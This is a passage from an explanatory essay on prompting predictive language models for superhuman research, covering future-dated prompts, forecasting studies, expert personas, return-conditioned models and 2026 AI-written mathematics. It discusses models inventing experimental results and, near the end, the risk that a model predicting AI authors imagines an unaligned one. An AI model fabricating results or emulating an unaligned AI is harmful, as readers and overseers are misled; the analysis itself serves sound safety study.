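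It is hard to give the model enough practice at predicting far ahead. Documents written close together in time provide many examples, but each covers only a short step into the future, while documents written far apart provide few examples. Thirty years of data contain thirty one-year steps, three ten-year steps that don't overlap, and one thirty-year step. Hubinger and colleagues expect that if a model can reliably predict a minute ahead, developers could extend this much further, but they admit that this makes the model less likely to generalise to long periods without extra work. The data also contain no examples of what follows a kind of event that has never occurred.

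One proposal for getting excellent work from the present instead is to remove from the training data the information that makes such work implausible. Nothing the model has read then conflicts with the condition, so the model doesn't need to explain how the condition came about. This works only if the model doesn't also learn to predict the filtering. A model that inferred that someone was deleting certain documents would predict an edited record of our world rather than a different world.

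### Forecasts told as stories

*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment that seemed to show future-dated prompts working. The two economists asked the ChatGPT versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data officially ended in September 2021, about events in 2022. Sometimes they asked for a prediction directly, and sometimes for a story set after the event in which a character reports what happened. In the Academy Awards story, a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter reads out the nominees and the winner. Two assistants ran each prompt 50 times. This table shows how often GPT-4 named the real winner.

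| Award in 2022 | Winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | *Coda* | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference comes from refusals. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 gave no prediction almost half the time and several names another 26% of the time. It chose Smith in 19% of the trials and Denzel Washington in 7%, so when it named one person it was right about 73% of the time. The story left it little choice but to name somebody. The Best Actress results are harder to explain this way. Only about 22% of the direct answers that named one person named Chastain, and the most common choice was Kristen Stewart. In the stories, Chastain came first with 42%, so the story changed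 whom GPT-4 named as well as how often it named one person.

A story prompt can produce a confident but wrong answer. Given one, GPT-3.5 named J. K. Simmons as the winner of Best Supporting Actor 83% of the time and Kotsur, the actual winner, only 2% of the time.

The economic forecasts were weaker. Both models refused to forecast inflation directly. In a story where an unnamed economist lectured to students, most of the monthly figures were wrong. When the story had Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, giving a speech in October 2022, GPT-4's figures varied widely and were closer to a survey of American consumers' expectations than to actual inflation. For October 2021, only a month after the training data ended, 90% of the answers lay between 2.5% and 6.25%. When Pham and Cunningham first told the model about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Powell's figures became lower and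 less accurate. If the model had been working out the consequences of new events, this information should have helped.

The model's success with actors and failure with inflation could both come from imitating a well-informed author in 2021, without predicting text from 2022. An author who wanted a believable scene of the ceremony would probably give the award to a favourite, and the press had treated Smith as a strong contender through that year. The same author might have Powell read out figures close to what people expected.

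The model may also have remembered the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers publish a knowledge cut-off to tell users when answers may be out of date and don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only pretraining, while later training on human preferences adds newer information, and the real cut-off can be up to a few months after the stated one. A model's release date is a safer limit on what it has seen, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a year after the ceremony, so by that limit it could have seen the answers.

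Pham and Cunningham found that neither model could name the teams in the last four of the 2022 college basketball tournament, the winning lottery numbers or the highest-grossing films of early 2022. When they repeated the experiments in May 2024, after OpenAI had updated the training data to include these events, GPT-4's accuracy rose substantially and in many cases reached 100%. This suggests that the earlier answers were mostly guesses from older text, not recall of the events.

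Later models did worse with stories. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events in the second half of 2024. The story prompt asked for a script in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question, set on the day the answer became known. The models received the same news summaries under both prompts and forecast each question five times. Lu scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

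| Model | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

The standard errors are mostly between 0.01 and 0.02, so the changes for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B could be due to chance. The losses for o3 and o3-pro are large. Refusals were rare in the direct condition, so the story no longer has the main advantage it had in 2023.

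Lu also had to state emphatically in the prompt that the two forecasters never got anything wrong. Otherwise, the model sometimes wrote a script in which they discussed and sighed over their failed forecast. That scene is reasonable in fiction, but it shows the problem with asking for fiction to get a forecast, since a story about experts can be convincing whether or not they are right.

Both experiments give little evidence about asking for text from 2050, because they looked only a short way ahead. The Academy Awards took place six months after the stated cut-off, and Lu's questions were resolved an average of 38 days after the forecast. All these models had also been trained further as assistants, so a base model given the opening of a dated article might behave differently.

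### Models whose data end in the past

A cleaner test needs a model that has certainly read nothing written after a known date. Researchers have built several families of such models, mostly to stop forecasting models from using information about the future. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes these families and adds a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, along with models trained on it. TiMaGPT consists of twelve small models with cut-offs from 2011 to 2022. ChronoGPT has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The Ranke-4B models have cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and 80 billion tokens of training text. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained only on English text from before 1913.

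These models are tiny compared with current assistants, so a poor forecast may reflect the model's size. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, train such models to follow instructions and describe their forecasting accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how much of the future people could have predicted from the text of the time, without any leak of later information. A larger model trained on the same text might predict more.

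It is also difficult to keep text written after a model's cut-off out of its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests its models on 2,344 historical events by measuring how surprising each event is to a model, in bits per byte of text, and by asking questions about the events. If a model can answer a question about something that happened after its cut-off, later text has probably leaked into its training data. Even a correct answer about an earlier event might come from a modern account that leaked in. The surprise scores begin to rise around each model's cut-off and reach a higher level afterwards. A modern model used for comparison shows no such rise, presumably because its training data covered all the events.

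The rise confirms that the cut-off worked. It also shows that the models did not predict these events in enough detail to make them unsurprising, though nobody would expect a model from 1913 to predict particular battles. A model that fails at this can still extrapolate slower changes, such as which scientific problems people are working on.

Model families with several cut-offs would allow a more direct test of prompting with a future date. Someone could give the 1913 model a page headed 1930 and compare its text with what people wrote in 1930. If the text used ideas that first appeared after 1913, and careful checks ruled out a leak, that would be evidence of extrapolation. If it read like a 1913 author's fantasy of 1930, the model would be imitating future text rather than predicting it. Repeating the test on models with later cut-offs could show how the result changes with the gap between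 the cut-off and the date on the page.

Measuring a small forecasting skill is hard even with clean data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tests whether language models improve estimates of the current quarter's economic growth before the official figures appear, either by understanding a central bank's documents or by remembering what happened next. It uses 150 forecast dates across 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024. Neither the text nor the memory produced an improvement distinguishable from chance. Tests on a model's internal state can show that it could use information from the future, but confirming that it does requires comparing forecasts, and 50 quarters give that comparison little statistical power.

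If two forecasters are equally good, each will be closer to the truth in about half of 50 independent quarters. One would have to be closer in at least 33 of them before we could rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Single years can also dominate the result, so *Reading or Remembering?* recommends recalculating the improvement with each period left out in turn, and it checks 2020 and 2021 in particular. It also recommends reporting the smallest effect that the test could have detected. Responding to a prompt dated 2050 means forecasting a whole field over decades, and there are far fewer independent historical cases of that than there are quarters of economic growth.

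## Asking for work better than any expert's

A prompt dated 2050 is useful only if the model can write at the level researchers will have reached by then, and nobody at that level wrote any of its training data. Undated prompts can have the same problem. A model that has learned to predict human mathematicians may be unable to write a proof that none of them could find, however well the prompt is written.

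A model's work could surpass an expert's in two ways. It could predict ordinary experts working for longer than any of them has time for, which needs no new skill, or it could produce a single piece of work better than anything in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues hope for modest gains of the second kind. They call a model "narrowly superhuman" if it is slightly better than people at individual tasks, even if it could predict many such workers over a long period.

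### Why predicting an author can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human text need not stop improving at the human level. In one of his examples, a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the page chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. The model sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what follows. There are about 404 million ten-digit primes. A model that treated them all as equally likely would have a log loss of about 20 nats on the first one, while a model that could factor the product would have a loss near zero. Training therefore favours learning to factor, even though the people who write such pages don't have to. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to manage this with large primes.

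The order of the text matters because the author had the answer before writing the question, while the model has to predict the answer from the question. Similarly, researchers run an experiment before they write the results section of a paper, but a model has to predict the numbers from the description of the method. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone so accurately that she makes the same errors. She has to work out which errors that person would make, without necessarily being as prone to error herself.

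Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is a harder task than "being an actual human". Several readers objected to the comparison. One pointed out that being a human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people do better at it. Yudkowsky then endorsed a weaker claim, which the critics mostly accept. People can always get better at many tasks, including chess and calculating digits of pi, so a system trained on such a task won't necessarily stop at human ability. One reader added that you can't infer much about how low a particular network's penalty will get from the lowest penalty possible in theory.

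The argument is about what a model can learn, but what the model writes still depends on the author it predicts. A model that could factor large numbers would put wrong factors into a predicted page of a child's homework. To get the right factors, someone has to find a document in which the right answer is also the most likely text. The list of primes is one such document. Its author doesn't have to be a genius or live in a strange world, only to have had an easier way to get the answer.

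Finished text also leaves out much of the work behind it. People spend hours or days on some of the text that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a model can solve harder problems if it writes out its reasoning step by step, since this gives it more computation. But each step is a prediction of somebody's reasoning, so we can trust the conclusion only if the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner.

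### Averaging out individual mistakes

Chess provides direct evidence that a predictive model can beat the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small networks to predict the next character in game records from Lichess, a chess website. They trained one network only on games by players rated below 1000, one on games by players below 1300, and one on games by players below 1500. They gave the networks neither the rules nor the players' ratings. They then rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three of its levels.

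The results depended on the temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours likely moves. At temperature 1, it draws moves with the probabilities the network predicts, and near zero it almost always plays the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1500. The third network did not exceed 1500, the rating of the best players it was trained on.

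Zhang and colleagues prove that temperature 1 can't produce this gain in a simple setting where every player contributes equally to the training data. The network's predicted probabilities are the average of the players' own, so its expected score is the average of theirs, and at least one player does as well or better. A low temperature can beat every player because it works like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six worse moves at random. The best move has a predicted probability of 40% and each of the others 10%, so a network that always plays the most likely move gets this position right every time.

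The vote can also combine different people's knowledge. If ten authors each know one subject perfectly and guess among 100 possible answers in the other nine, then in every subject the right answer has a predicted probability of 10.9% and each wrong answer 0.9%. The most likely answer is therefore right in all ten subjects, although each author knows only one. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

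But the vote fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, the network will fall into it every time. The data also need enough variety. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. Consistent with this, moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating ceilings, at least in the positions common enough to compare, mostly from openings and endings.

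Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Across 100 games by the network trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. The network chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions.

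Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors in this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise. The gain also came from a sampling setting, not a prompt, and the same setting can make the results worse when the prompt is unlikely. In the earlier example, forgers and parodists wrote 99% of the papers whose titles claimed to solve a famous problem. Favouring the most likely continuation would further raise the chance of a forgery.

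### How an opening lowers the level of play

A prompt can affect how well a model plays chess by changing its estimate of who is playing. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tested whether a model makes such an estimate. Karvonen trained a 16-layer network on 16 million Lichess games with an average rating of 1,690, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the network's internal state whether a player was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050. The classifier was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network, and 69.3% on a network of the same size with random weights. The trained network had learned to estimate the players' strength without seeing a rating, because strength helps to predict the next move.

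Karvonen also took the average internal state over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this difference to a network's state should make it predict the moves of stronger players, and subtracting it should make it predict those of weaker ones. The table shows the percentage of points each network won over 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level, which plays at about 1300. A draw counts as half a win.

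| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

By the usual rating formula, the 16-layer network gains only about 20 points from a normal start. It then plays at about 1470, which is still below the average of its training games. Karvonen suggests that the gain was small because the network was already close to the limit of its ability.

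After 20 random moves, the gain is about 230 points. The classifier labelled 99.4% of games with such openings as low-skill. Karvonen tentatively suggests that the network treats the strange opening as a sign of weak players and predicts weak moves to match. Unfamiliar positions can't fully explain the drop, since changing only the estimate of the players' strength reversed much of it.

Twenty random moves, an unlikely prompt, made the network play far below its ability. Similarly, if someone writes the opening of a paper by an imaginary genius, the text may show signs of an ordinary writer, and the model may continue at that level. Pushing harder for skill helps only up to a point. When the adjustment was too large, Karvonen's networks produced illegal moves and random characters. Conditioning on play far above any human's would also suggest that the player is a chess engine.

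### Praise that nobody would write in earnest

A simpler way to ask for skill is to describe the author as skilled. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Cleo Nardo explains that a prompt introducing Alice as a smart and honest assistant with access to an encyclopaedia normally gets better answers than a bare question, because characters described this way on the internet are more likely to reply correctly.

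Nardo then considers Jane, who has an IQ of 9000 and a computer with unlimited power. No truthful writer would describe a real person like this, so the text is probably fiction. Clever characters in bad fiction make stupid mistakes whenever the plot needs them, so Jane should give worse answers than Alice.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that the phrase "a leading mathematician" appears in 50 true accounts for every 10 stories, while "the greatest mathematician of all time, who can solve any problem" appears in one true account for every 30 stories. If the mathematicians in true accounts answer 90% of questions correctly and those in stories answer 40% correctly, a model would answer about 82% correctly when prompted with the first description and about 42% with the second.

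Adding a sentence that says the story is definitely true does not solve the problem, because that sentence is part of the same text and the model can treat it as fiction too. Jermyn's prompt with 132 proofs avoids this by showing Alice's skill instead of asserting it. Nardo reports no measurements, but the argument fits Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which a real trivia site's address helped much more than made-up ones. The model had seen what pages with the real address were like.

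Nardo also points out that even a perfect predictor of the internet would give wrong answers when those are the common ones. For example, it would often say that red angers bulls. This is like the trap that most chess players fall into, but in text. A larger model may repeat such misconceptions more reliably.

### Tests of expert personas

Several groups have tested a mild version of this prompt, telling an assistant that it is an expert. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried 162 roles with four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement over giving no role.

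*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Giving a model an expert role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Even Llama-3.1-70B, one of the most successful models, improved on only 37% of tasks when the role named a fairly specific field. Gemma-2-27b did worse on 22% of tasks when the role named a very narrow field, twice as many as it improved on.

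If a model treats the role as evidence about the author, a better-qualified author should lead to better answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that it did, but the effects were small. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points for each level of education, 0.2 for each step closer to the subject and 0.8 for each degree of specialisation. Irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, could matter much more. The least favourable of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case, and larger models were no less sensitive to them.

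The effect also depends on what the test measures. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 roles on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, where another model grades written answers, expert roles raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing and science, and lowered them in mathematics, coding and the humanities.

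Hu and colleagues explain that the science role added no knowledge, but led to a more structured format that the grading model preferred. In one mathematics question, Mistral-7B correctly calculated that two dice have a 35 in 36 chance of totalling at least 3. When the prompt described it as a mathematics expert, it miscounted the outcomes and got the question wrong. But for models with additional training on long chains of reasoning, almost any role improved scores in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the question. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt.

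*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies suggest that giving a model a role can improve its reasoning. In studies that gave models a demographic background, the outcome depended heavily on the prompt's wording and the test's design.

These experiments don't test whether a prompt can bring out superhuman work, because people already know the answers to the questions. They also use assistants that developers have trained to answer well without a role, so adding one may give little new information about how good the answer should be. They do show that the words "you are an expert" are weak evidence of expertise, because adding those words can change an answer's style without making it more accurate.

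### Asking for a high score

Researchers can avoid the problem of false praise by labelling the training data with how well each author really did. To build a return-conditioned model such as Decision Transformer, they record many attempts at a task, such as a game, and the score of each. They train a network to predict each action from the situation and the score that followed. To use the network, they fill in a high score and take the action it predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) explains that these models predict which action usually came next in the attempts that ended with the desired result.

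In a game without chance, this can work well for any score that appears in the data, because repeating the same moves gives the same score. But someone who wants superhuman play has to ask for more than the best recorded score. The network is trying to learn

P(action | situation, score) = P(action and score | situation) / P(score | situation)

and above the best recorded score both terms on the right are zero. Every possible action then fits the data equally well, and the result depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. A theorem by Paster and colleagues shows when such a system can reliably achieve a score, but it covers only scores that have some chance of appearing in the data.

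A small example shows how extrapolation can fail. The data contain two games that pass through the same position halfway. The first earns 8 points and then 2, for a total of 10. The second earns 3 and then 9, for a total of 12. A player could earn 17 by opening like the first game and finishing like the second, but the higher total goes with the second game's opening. If a model trained on these games continues that trend when someone asks for 17, it will open like the second game and score 12. A system that learns by reward can try new combinations and see what they score, but a model trained only on recorded attempts can't.

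Chance creates a problem even for scores that do appear in the data. Paster and colleagues imagine a choice between three actions, which the people in the data took equally often. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average, and one of these pays 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. Of all the attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third won that gamble. A network asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

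(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

More data would not help, because the network has learned the correct probabilities. The attempts that earned 1 don't include the ones where the same gamble lost.

The researchers found the same problem in tests where the best possible average score was 1. A return-conditioned network scored −0.02 on the gambling task, 0.80 at Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and 0.57 at the puzzle game 2048. Their method, ESPER, scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81. It sorts the recorded attempts into groups so that knowing the group doesn't help predict chance events, then labels each attempt with its group's average score, so a winning gamble gets the same label as a losing one.

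This correction requires a record of the failures, which ordinary text often lacks. Suppose that 10,000 fund managers have an even chance of beating the market each year, and five skilled managers have an 80% chance. On average, about ten managers from the first group and half a manager from the second will beat the market every year for ten years. A model conditioned on a newsletter by a manager with a perfect ten-year record should therefore predict a lucky manager about 95% of the time. The manager will probably attribute the record to skill in the newsletter, because even a lucky manager is likely to believe that.

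### When asking for more gets less

We can calculate how far apparent merit reflects real quality. Let V be the quality of a piece of work and X everything else that affects how good it looks, including luck, lenient reviewers and false claims. Readers see only the total, t = V + X. If V and X are independent and both have a standard normal distribution, then

E[V | V + X = t] = t/2

True quality V and error X are interchangeable, so each accounts on average for half of the apparent quality V + X. Work that looks four standard deviations above average is therefore about two above in reality. Asking for higher apparent quality always raises the true quality on average, but only by half as much.

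This changes if very large errors are common enough. When V is standard normal, whatever the distribution of X,

E[V | V + X = t] = −d/dt log p(t)

where p is the probability density of the total. The expected quality is therefore high only if higher totals quickly become much rarer. The table shows the expected quality for three kinds of error. The first is the normal distribution. The second has density ½e^(−|x|), so large errors become rare more slowly. The third is the Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), in which very large errors are fairly common.

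| Apparent merit t | Normal error | Exponential tails | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If errors have exponential tails, quality levels off at one standard deviation above average, after which asking for more merit makes no difference. If errors are Cauchy, quality is highest when the requested merit, t, is between 2 and 3, and then falls back towards the average. When t is 8, the best explanation is that almost all of the work's apparent merit is error, because a quality of 8 is almost impossible under a normal distribution, while a Cauchy error of 8 is not especially rare.

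Real quality can have heavy tails too, since a few pieces of research may be far better than the rest. If V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the average V is again t/2, but nearly all of an extreme total usually comes from one of the two. About half of such work would then be brilliant, and the other half would be ordinary work with an enormous error. If quality has the heavier tail, a very high total is a good sign. It is hard to know which case applies to the documents a model learned from, because readers see only the total.

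### Results that nobody obtained

Fabrication is a likely source of very large errors, since a big false claim takes no more effort than a small one. Suppose that honest results follow a standard normal distribution, and that one paper in a thousand reports a fabricated result, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A reported result of 3 then has only about a 2% chance of being fabricated. The chance is 43% at 4 and more than 98% at 5. In the earlier example, passing a check that forgers rarely passed made the human researcher far more likely, but a bolder claim has the opposite effect because anybody can make one.

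Persona prompts may encourage something similar on a smaller scale, because invented details can make an answer sound more expert. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) therefore compares answers to the same task with and without a persona, and scores the depth of expert content separately from unsupported specific claims about the real world.

A model can still invent results when it predicts an honest and brilliant researcher. It hasn't run the experiment that the predicted paper describes, so it fills the results section with numbers the experiment might have produced. Suppose the model gives a treatment a 20% chance of working, and someone prompts it with the start of an honest paper about a trial that would reliably show whether the treatment works. About one sample in five will report success. If the prompt also says that the paper became famous, many more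 samples may report success, but the model has no new evidence about the treatment in our world, so its estimate there should still be 20%.

The condition can be more useful if the prompt leaves the choice of treatment open. But the predicted success may be partly luck, as with the drug that cured all ten patients, and the reader would need to run a real trial to find out.

A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. If a model writes a valid proof, it doesn't matter whether it was predicting a genius, a lucky amateur or a novelist. People can also test a program or an algorithm by running it, though tests may miss rare faults. But a table of measurements in a predicted paper is at best a forecast of what an experiment would find.

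## When the likeliest author is another AI

The most likely author matters when readers can't check the work as they would a proof. In the invented example of the breakthrough paper, the author was still an AI 82% of the time after a strict check. This assumed that AIs wrote ten times as many such papers as human researchers and that their papers passed the check almost as often. When Hubinger and colleagues made the argument in January 2023, few people would have said either was true of any field of research. By late 2026, both may be true in parts of mathematics.

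### How excellence points to an AI

Hubinger and colleagues expect predictive models to attribute more and more text to AIs for two reasons. AIs will write more of what appears on the internet, which raises the chance that any given article came from one. They will also get better, so very good work will be stronger evidence of an AI author. In their example, an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by an engine.

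In symbols:

odds that an engine played = (engine games / human games) × (chance that an engine's game is superb / chance that a human's game is superb)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1990 engines played 1% of recorded games, and that one human game in 10,000 was superb but only one engine game in a million. The odds that a superb game was played by humans were then about 9,900 to one. Suppose that by 2022 engines played half of all recorded games and nine in ten of those were superb, while human play had not changed. The odds are now 9,000 to one in favour of an engine. If engines still played only 1% of games, the odds would be 91 to one in their favour, so in this example their improved skill matters far more than their larger share of games. A person and an AI might write an ordinary essay equally well, so the odds for an essay depend almost entirely on the share of text written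 by AI.

A later date in the prompt raises both factors, because the model will probably expect more AIs in 2050 than today, and better ones.

### An article signed by an AI writer

Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint of this in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. They gave it the heading "The future of AI" and took the most likely token at each step. It wrote a bland article about lost jobs and the misuse of AI, and ended by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. They inferred that, at least by the end of the article, the model gave most of its probability to an AI author.

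They cautioned that the model's training after pretraining might have biased it towards calling itself an AI. When they put the words "This article was written by" directly after the heading, the model completed them with "Sophia", which is a woman's name and also the name of a well-known humanoid robot. It may therefore not have predicted an AI author from the start. It may have named an AI at the end because its own text looked like an AI's, or because articles that end with a line about authorship are mostly written by AIs. They got the same sample when they repeated the test that day but a different one later, so something about the model had probably changed. They also tested only one article, on the subject where AI authorship was most likely to come up.

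### How much text AIs now help to write

AI text has since become common, at least in science. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) summarises a preprint by Holzwarth and colleagues, who used shifts in word frequency to estimate the share of open-access biomedical papers that had help from a language model. The estimates are 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025. Earlier methods gave only a lower bound.

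The method can't distinguish a sentence that a model corrected from a whole section that it wrote, so this doesn't mean that AIs wrote nine papers in ten. Much of the use may be language editing. The rate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. In 2025, it was 37% in countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% elsewhere. The preprint covers only English-language papers in one archive and has not been peer reviewed.

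A paper may present a person's idea and measurements in an AI's prose, which blurs the difference between a human source and an AI source. A predictive model then can't reliably infer who had the idea from the style, or who wrote the words from the byline. Endorsements, which Hubinger and colleagues wanted to use to exclude forgers, have the same weakness. *Yapay zeka bilimi baltalayabilir mi?*, from the Turkish public broadcaster's TRT Haber, mentions a Stanford study which found that reviewers had written 17% of peer reviews with AI.

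### Research results from AI systems

In mathematics, AI systems now also do the research. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May 2026 one of the company's unreleased models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. It then presents ten more results on old open problems. According to Quartz (2026), all ten had complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI claimed it spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* claimed that a newer internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, including Navier–Stokes, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize.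 Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by this model on 372 groups of related results, announcing the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

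People seem to have got these results by asking directly for excellent work, without needing an imaginary author. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and that the company did not release its prompts. But thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line instructing the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". Willison quotes a similar prompt from Anthropic's work on weaknesses in cryptography, in which the model was asked for hard findings and not "low hanging fruit".

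It is still unclear how many of the 722 manuscripts are correct. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. He would treat the claim about single prompts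 as unverified until other people can use the model.

Engadget reported that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the mathematicians had not endorsed them.

Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting AI authors and requiring every output to be a proof that a machine can check. They doubted that this would work, because people don't know how to check most of what they want from an AI in this way, and a text could still harm its readers. The Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result runs without errors, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that it doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean version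 probably does solve the problem, but no machine has checked the paper's argument. In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has not published the proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before OpenAI publishes it.

AIs do much worse at other kinds of research. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University assessed 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity problems in 114. None of the papers met all the criteria set by scientists (EconoTimes, *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*). An excellent paper in such a field is still evidence of a human author, but that will probably stop being true sooner than Hubinger and colleagues would like.

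### When an AI really is the author

Suppose a predictive model has training text up to the end of 2026, and someone gives it the opening of a correct proof that had eluded mathematicians for decades. Suppose also that a single AI system wrote hundreds of recent documents of this kind. If most of those proofs are right, the model will be correct to predict an AI author, and more evidence of quality will make it more confident. Adding a mathematician's name won't change the prediction much, since a mathematician could put their name on a proof that an AI wrote.

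The manuscripts would partly solve one problem with asking for superhuman work by giving the model examples to learn from, but the model would also learn their weaknesses. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. If a model predicts more manuscripts like these, they should be just as hard to read and about as likely to contain a sign error.

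Someone who wants better work than today's AIs can produce has the original problem again, with those AIs in place of human experts. The most likely author is then an AI stronger than any that exists, and no such AI has written any of the training text. The model has to predict what such an AI would be like from sources such as novels, news reports and papers on AI safety.

If people keep feeding a model's output back into it, the model will at some point correctly infer that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. Hubinger and colleagues think this is still dangerous, because the model may not expect the most likely model of this kind to be aligned.

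### Why the AI's character matters

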